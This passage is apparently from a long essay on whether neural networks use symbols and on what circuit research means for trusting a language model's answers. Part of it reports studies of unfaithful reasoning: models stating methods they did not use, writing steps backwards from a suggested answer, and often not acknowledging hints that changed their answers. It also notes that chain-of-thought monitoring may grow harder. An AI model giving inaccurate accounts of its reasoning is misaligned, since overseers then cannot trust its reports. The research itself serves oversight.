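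The study is better evidence about language, where it counts against the view that environment explains everything. Twenty years of ASL did not give the late learners what native signers acquire in early childhood, so the timing matters, and something about the young learner must matter too. Schooling doesn't seem to be crucial, since Russin and colleagues cite evidence that people are sensitive to the hierarchical structure of sentences without formal education. For language, at least, an explanation that combines environment and the learner is more plausible than one that relies on either alone, but nobody has yet specified it in enough detail to predict which abilities a given childhood will produce.

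### Marr's levels and two opposite lessons

Yang and colleagues suggest that one can see their circuit as a "vindication" of the old claim that human cognitive abilities depend on some form of symbol processing, whether innate or learned. On their account, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that abstract reasoning needs symbols, but those who thought the symbols had to be built in were wrong, because the models developed their own.

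The circuit supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. It shows how some models solve a task, but showing that symbols are necessary would also require showing that systems without them fail. The weak GPT-2 models fit that pattern, since they have almost no symbol abstraction heads. Li and Webb's networks fit it less well, because some solved new problems with very low flip rates, which is suggestive but not conclusive, and their standard network worked without two of the three types of head.

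Taylor Webb, the last author of the study by Yang and colleagues, also co-wrote *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, which stresses nearly the opposite lesson. Griffiths and colleagues point out that psychologists inferred symbols in the mind largely from behaviour. People combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly, and for a long time only symbolic models could do the same, but neural networks now can too. In one study, about 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. This behavioural evidence therefore no longer favours a symbolic mind.

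Griffiths and colleagues want to keep symbols, but in a different role. They use a distinction by the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated three levels at which one can explain a mind. One can also explain bird flight at different levels, by the aerodynamics that shows why a wing produces lift, or by the feathers, muscles and bones that make it possible for the bird to fly.

| Level | Question | Applied to "John loves Mary" |
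|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Work out who loves whom, in a language where either name can fill either role |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | Bind each name to a role, look the sentence up in a table, or something else |
| Implementation | What physically carries out those steps? | Neurons or computer chips |

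Griffiths and colleagues place symbolic systems at the computational level. In their view, language, logic and computer code define the problems that people and language models learn to solve, and networks offer an increasingly complete account of the algorithm, which only approximates the symbolic ideal. Fodor and Pylyshyn put symbols at the level of the algorithm and networks below, as the machinery that carries it out. Much of the disagreement is about whether symbols should move up to the computational level and networks up to the algorithmic level.

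Behaviour that looks logical cannot settle the debate, because a system might apply rules of logic or only approximate their answers. Circuits are better evidence because they concern the algorithm itself. Griffiths and colleagues write that support for symbols at the algorithmic level will need either new kinds of evidence or a better understanding of how networks might produce these behaviours by implementing symbolic systems. They also cite circuit studies that researchers can interpret as a form of symbol processing.

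The two papers' findings are compatible. It can be true both that systematic behaviour doesn't prove that a mind uses symbols and that some language models use something like symbols to produce it. The papers disagree about what the findings imply about people. The argument against a symbolic mind relies on networks as examples of systems that do without symbols. If the symbolic reading of the heads in Llama-3.1 70B is right, that model is not such an example, at least on the ABA task. Its success would show that a network can learn symbols, but leave open whether a network can do without them. The bag of heuristics for arithmetic would be a better example for Griffiths and colleagues, though a less impressive one.

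*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) provides a third piece of evidence. In this study, language models matched people's learning of logical rules more closely than symbolic models with built-in logical concepts did. The study concludes that the language models may be doing more than implementing existing theories of logical thought. That conclusion is fair for existing theories, but a network that fits the data better than one symbolic model could still be running a different symbolic program, and only examining the network's internals could rule that out.

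### Approximate symbols

McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, their name for Smolensky's 1988 position that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. They reject both the view that networks make symbols unnecessary and the view that successful networks simply implement symbols. Yang and colleagues likewise describe their model as running an approximate version of the three stages, so they are closer to limitivism than the word "vindication" suggests.

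One reason for this view is that the edits in GPT-OSS worked about 90 per cent of the time, which is too often for the structure to be irrelevant, but not often enough for GPT-OSS to be running an exact program. Another reason comes from a separate network that McCoy and colleagues trained to reconstruct a sentence from the language model's activation at the full stop. On complex sentences, this network was 71 per cent accurate with real activations from the middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96 per cent accurate with the fitted tensor products, although it had never trained on the latter. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real activations are blurred versions of an ideal symbolic structure. A more cautious reading is that the fitted versions keep only words and roles, and omit information that interferes with reconstructing the sentence but that GPT-OSS may well need for something else.

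McCoy and colleagues do not say which limit they mean. It could be unlimited training, unlimited size, perfect numerical precision or the absence of noise. This vagueness makes their position hard to refute, and it gives a classical theorist an easy reply. Every real computer makes occasional errors, but nobody concludes that it runs only an approximate program. If a network's departures from the symbolic algorithm are random noise, they are no more interesting than a computer's errors.

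The departures from exact symbol processing become interesting if they follow a pattern. The leftover token information in the heads that Yang and colleagues studied is a good candidate for such a pattern, because an exact program that worked only on roles would reason the same way about any subject matter. If experiments confirmed that this information changes the answers, approximate symbol processing would be a distinct theory, with predictions that neither an exact symbol system nor a table of associations makes.

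### Mere and informative implementation

In Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, a network could succeed only by implementing a classical system, in which case psychologists could ignore its details. Russin and colleagues find two problems with this. The first is that Fodor and Pylyshyn treated the possibility that a successful network was running a classical program as nearly certain, without checking. Defining a classical architecture as anything that behaves systematically would make it certain. But then calling a mind classical would only redescribe its behaviour, and the classical theory would lose the explanatory value that made it better than behaviourism.

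Whether a network implements a classical system is an empirical question, and studying its circuits is the best way to answer it. The answer is easy for the hybrids engineers sometimes build, in which a network recognises images and passes the results to an ordinary symbolic program. These are systematic because of the program. In trained networks, researchers have so far mostly found mechanisms that match classical theory in some respects and differ in others.

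The second problem is the assumption that psychologists can't learn anything from an implementation. Russin and colleagues distinguish "mere" implementations from informative ones, which lead to changes in the theory they implement. A reasonable test is whether the details predict behaviour that the symbolic description leaves out. The waves in Exoo and colleagues' adder are probably mere implementation, because the network adds correctly whichever way it represents the numbers. The blurred positions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in language models are more informative. Because of the blurring, we would expect a model to confuse neighbouring items in the middle of a long list, which a program with a separate slot for each item would not do. A psychologist who found that people made the same mistakes would have good reason to care about the mechanism.

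### Three questions

Goodale and Mascarenhas could accept nearly all of this and still say that the challenge stands. For them the debate has always been about why punctate minds do not occur, not whether a network can behave systematically. Neither a complete diagram of a network nor a perfect test score would answer that question.

People on both sides have conflated three questions. The first is whether networks can be systematic. In principle this was never in doubt, and for any particular network we can test how far its abilities extend. The second is how a given network does it. Studying its circuits can show whether John's role is separate from John's name, and whether the network handles both sentences with the same operation or with two shortcuts that happen to give the right answers. The third is why minds of a certain kind are systematic at all. Finding a circuit in one network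 can't settle this, because it doesn't explain why other networks, or other people, should have the same one.

Circuit evidence is still relevant to whether training can reliably produce systematic networks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* accepts that one systematic network would not count against the 1988 argument, but adds that a training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict the argument's main criticism. To check whether a method is reliable, researchers have to recognise the right mechanism and count how often it forms. Behaviour alone would have misled Li and Webb, because their most biased networks did as well as the others on ordinary tests.

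Even a training method that reliably produced systematic networks might not satisfy Goodale and Mascarenhas, who fault Lake and Baroni for never saying how their training guarantees or explains systematicity. Such a method would refute the claim that networks can be systematic only by luck or careful wiring, but it could work every time without anyone knowing why. Exoo and colleagues' derivation comes closer to an explanation, but it covers one small network and one step of training.

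Demanding a guarantee also holds networks to a stricter standard than symbolic systems. Goodale and Mascarenhas say that symbolic systems are systematic "by default", but acknowledge that dissatisfaction with this argument led Steven Phillips and William Wilson to look for something stronger in category theory, a branch of mathematics. Goodale and Mascarenhas ask for a level of analysis that can state and explain the pattern among aRb, bRa and the rest. Griffiths and colleagues can already state it, because their computational level describes the problem in terms of a, b and R. They still need to explain why a learner that faces the whole problem ends up solving all of it instead of only the parts it practised. Aizawa's argument left the classical side with the same question about learning.

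The most direct experiment for people would be to train many networks on something like a child's experience, look for the mechanism in each, and see what prevents it from appearing. Researchers have begun to train networks on child-sized amounts of language and on video from head-mounted cameras, but according to Griffiths and colleagues, these networks do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

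## What circuit evidence implies for trusting a model's reasoning

Someone deciding whether to believe a language model's answer needs to know whether it is likely to be right, not why minds are systematic. The grounds for thinking it is right can be a track record, knowledge of the process that produced it, or an independent check of the result. An employer, for example, might accept a bookkeeper's total because her totals have been right for years, because he knows that she enters every receipt twice and compares the results, or because he has added up the receipts himself. Circuit research provides the second of these grounds, knowledge of the process.

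### A proof that anyone can check

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's language model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

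None of these criteria concerns how Claude found the proof. The proof would be just as correct if Claude had reached every line through a collection of shortcuts, so readers can trust it without taking a view on systematicity. For the same reason, the proof's correctness is little evidence of how Claude produced it.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check in which Lean's own checker accepted all 175,187 files. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million declarations the theorems depend on. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but this doesn't make them circular, because the checkers are ordinary programs, the scripts are public, and dozens of other people had already compiled the same code.

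A person can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written for human readers, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

This kind of check also needs an exact statement. Mathematicians have one, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reduces the need to recheck the same proof by hand. A doctor who asks a model which of two illnesses better fits a patient's symptoms has no such statement, and must rely mostly on the model's track record and whatever people know about how it works.

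### What a circuit adds to a track record

A model's track record is evidence about cases like those already tested. Kästner and Crook point out that there are usually far too many possible inputs to test them all. They ask readers to imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness as CLIP, the image model that mistook a labelled apple for a phone. Its developers could test it on thousands of bags without including one with a misleading label.

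Knowing a model's mechanism can help us decide where to look for such failures. For example, when numbers are added, carries move from right to left, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that models compensate by looking one digit ahead. To choose the hundreds digit of a sum, such a model uses the hundreds and tens digits of the numbers being added but not the units. The table shows when one digit of lookahead is enough.

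| Sum | Tens digits | Do the tens settle the hundreds digit? |
|---|---|---|
| 147 + 231 = 378 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Yes, they can't produce a carry |
| 182 + 251 = 433 | 8 + 5 = 13 | Yes, they always produce a carry |
| 142 + 255 = 397 | 4 + 5 = 9 | No, it depends on the units |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 4 + 5 = 9 | No, it depends on the units |

If the digits are random, the tens add up to 9 in 10 per cent of sums, and the units produce a carry in 45 per cent of those. A model that never carried into the hundreds when the tens added up to 9 would get the hundreds digit wrong in only 4.5 per cent of random sums, but it would fail on every sum like the last one in the table. Someone who knew the mechanism could list such sums before testing the model.

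*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) reports a successful prediction of this type. Its analysis of how a small transformer adds implied that the network would do badly on one rare kind of sum, and an experiment confirmed this. A confirmed prediction is better evidence than an explanation given after the failure, such as the account of why Tang and colleagues' network failed when the function's letter moved to the front.

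A known mechanism can also justify confidence in untested cases. If a model looks one digit ahead when adding, we have no reason to expect it to fail on a new pair of numbers whose tens digits add up to 7. But this inference assumes that the mechanism produces the answer.

### Other mechanisms in the same model

That assumption is often wrong, even for small networks. Wu and colleagues' network learned to follow chains of variables but kept its shortcut for digits on line 1. Li and Webb's most biased networks passed ordinary tests but failed when tokens exchanged roles.

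Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B. The module represents numbers on circles and helps the model work out, for instance, which month comes six months after August. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by contrast, found a bag of heuristics. Both accounts could be right, because a large model has room for a general module and many heuristics. Finding the module therefore doesn't show that the model uses it for any particular sum.

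One component can also switch off another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default. When a question mentions a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress that circuit and the model answers. When the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, these features may still suppress the circuit, and the model then makes something up. Testing the refusal circuit on its own would not reveal this problem.

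A mechanism may also matter for only part of a task. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the position of every disc from its activations, and when they edited that internal board, the network made moves that were legal only on the edited board. Near the end of a game, however, the network seemed to rely less on this board, which a study of only the middle of the game would not have shown. The researchers suspect that simpler heuristics take over when few squares are left.

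### Content effects in models and people

An argument's subject matter can interfere with the circuit that processes its logical form. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. The researchers found a circuit that processed the logical structure correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the content often overrode it. The model readily accepted that all apples are fruits, given that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits. It was less likely to accept that some apples are institutions, given that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions.

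These two arguments have different forms. One concludes something about all apples and the other about some, and in modern logic the second also needs the assumption that apples exist. Part of the difference could therefore come from the form. A cleaner comparison would keep the form fixed and change only the nouns.

Griffiths and colleagues noted that people are also swayed by whether a conclusion fits what they already know. A content effect therefore doesn't show that a model has no grasp of logical form, just as it doesn't show this about a person. But similar errors can have different causes, and one cause in models may be the leftover token information that Yang and colleagues found.

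Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a heuristic and override it. A logic student, for example, can replace "apples" and "institutions" with letters and look only at the form. But people often don't use this ability, or the effect would have disappeared from experiments. A model can also rewrite an argument in letters if a user asks it to, so the difference may be one of degree.

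The similarity makes human review a weaker check on a model's reasoning. If a model accepts a bad argument because the conclusion is believable, a human reviewer is likely to find the conclusion believable too. A program that checks only the argument's form would not share that bias.

### Written reasoning and the process behind it

Asking a model how it reached an answer is easier than tracing its circuits, but the model's description can be inaccurate. When Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Beckmann and Queloz report that the estimate was about 92, which together with a final 5 gives 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

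Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic from text in which people explain it, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. On this account, the model accurately described how people add and was mistaken, rather than lying, when it gave that as its own method.

Claude gave that description after the answer, so it could not have influenced the result. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer might influence it, because the model reads its own text as it continues. Anthropic found that when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its activations included the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. But when Claude needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of it. When they suggested an answer to a hard problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps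 that would lead to that answer.

Finding no sign of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding the square root, because Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Tracing is useful for research but far too slow for checking every answer, since it took a person several hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Other researchers have measured how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the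 test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The overall rate was 53.9 per cent for sycophancy hints, which test whether a model defers to an answer someone else suggests.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. In Young, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is much larger than 12.9 points.

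It also matters whether one reads a model's reasoning or the answer it gives the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the final answer would miss the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. The reasoning seems to reveal the hint much more often, but the study counted keywords, which can appear even when the reasoning doesn't acknowledge that the hint changed the answer.

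These experiments test whether a model acknowledges something in the prompt that influenced its answer. They don't test whether it can describe its own circuit, which is harder. A model could acknowledge every hint and still wrongly say that it adds by carrying the 1. Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete, though. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can help people monitor a model, for example by revealing that the model is planning something it shouldn't do.

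It is uncertain how long chain-of-thought monitoring will remain useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, so the trend may well continue.

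In a method by Lyu and colleagues, which Young describes, the written steps certainly produce the answer because the model translates the question into a computer program and ordinary software runs it. Anyone can inspect or rerun those steps. The model may still mistranslate the question, for instance by confusing the lender with the borrower, and the method doesn't work for questions that nobody can turn into a program.

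### Whether a mixture can understand

Beckmann and Queloz ask whether models with so many mechanisms understand anything. They take understanding to be the grasping of connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, as when one internal feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts and can keep those facts up to date, as Othello-GPT does when it tracks the board during a game. Principled understanding replaces a store of separate facts with a rule that generates them. Their example is a small network trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. It first memorised the sums in its training data and later learned to calculate them by adding angles on a circle.

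They argue that transformers have mechanisms of all three kinds, so it is wrong to dismiss them as merely counting which words occur together. But they also describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, like an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Good test results can't show whether the model relied on a few general principles or on many shallow heuristics, and its best mechanisms may be outweighed by the others. They conclude that we cannot trust such a model as we trust minds that strive to explain many things with few principles.

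They are right about test results, but a mixture of methods isn't necessarily unreliable. The clock network combines five circular calculations, none of which identifies the answer sharply enough on its own. Several rough methods can be very dependable together if they fail on different inputs. The danger is greatest when they all fail on the same inputs, or when a poor method has the most influence on inputs that need a good one.

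Understanding is also neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People rightly trust a pocket calculator, which understands nothing, because engineers know what its circuits do and have tested them. And a model with a working circuit for logical form may still reject a valid argument about apples. So whether the relevant circuit controls the answer matters more to users than whether the model understands logic.

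Researchers may be able to separate some of the mechanisms a model uses to reason from those it uses to recall memorised material. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model's weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model got worse at reciting memorised text and at answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. That suggests its reasoning did not depend mainly on memorised examples, although some of it may have.

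### Evidence for trust in a stated domain

The most demanding standard comes from an early version of *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024), which called a circuit "known-good" only if researchers understood its algorithm, they had tested all its edge cases, and its accuracy was 99.9999 per cent.

If a model makes no mistakes on n random problems, one can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing by random testing alone that it makes fewer than one mistake in a million therefore takes about three million problems without an error. Even then, the model might always fail on some extremely rare kind of sum. Researchers who know the model's algorithm can work out which rare kinds it might get wrong and test each of them directly.

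Ordinary language has no complete list of edge cases, so anyone who claims that a model is trustworthy has to specify which cases the claim covers. Suppose a firm wants a model to read loan agreements and report who owes money to whom. The firm should first specify how long the agreements can be, how many parties they can have and how they may be worded. The tests should include pairs of agreements that differ only in who lends and who borrows, as well as unexpected cases, such as a bank that owes money to a customer, which a model that relied on what usually happens would get wrong.

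Experiments on the model's activations should then show that exchanging the two roles reverses the answer, and that replacing a name changes only the name. The proposed circuit should also give nearly all the right answers with the rest of the model neutralised, since otherwise other mechanisms may be producing many of the answers. Finally, researchers should use the circuit to predict where the model will fail. If they expect trouble with parties in the middle of a long list, mistakes should be common there and rare elsewhere. Mistakes elsewhere would suggest that they had missed something.

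All this evidence would apply to only one version of the model. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* found that when a network learned both addition and subtraction, some of its addition circuits came to perform both operations. Further training can therefore change what a component does, so the firm would have to repeat the tests after each update.

This would be a lot of work for one narrow task, and the model could still get any particular agreement wrong. Looking up the borrower's name in the document takes a minute, and for a large loan it would be worth doing however good the circuit evidence was.
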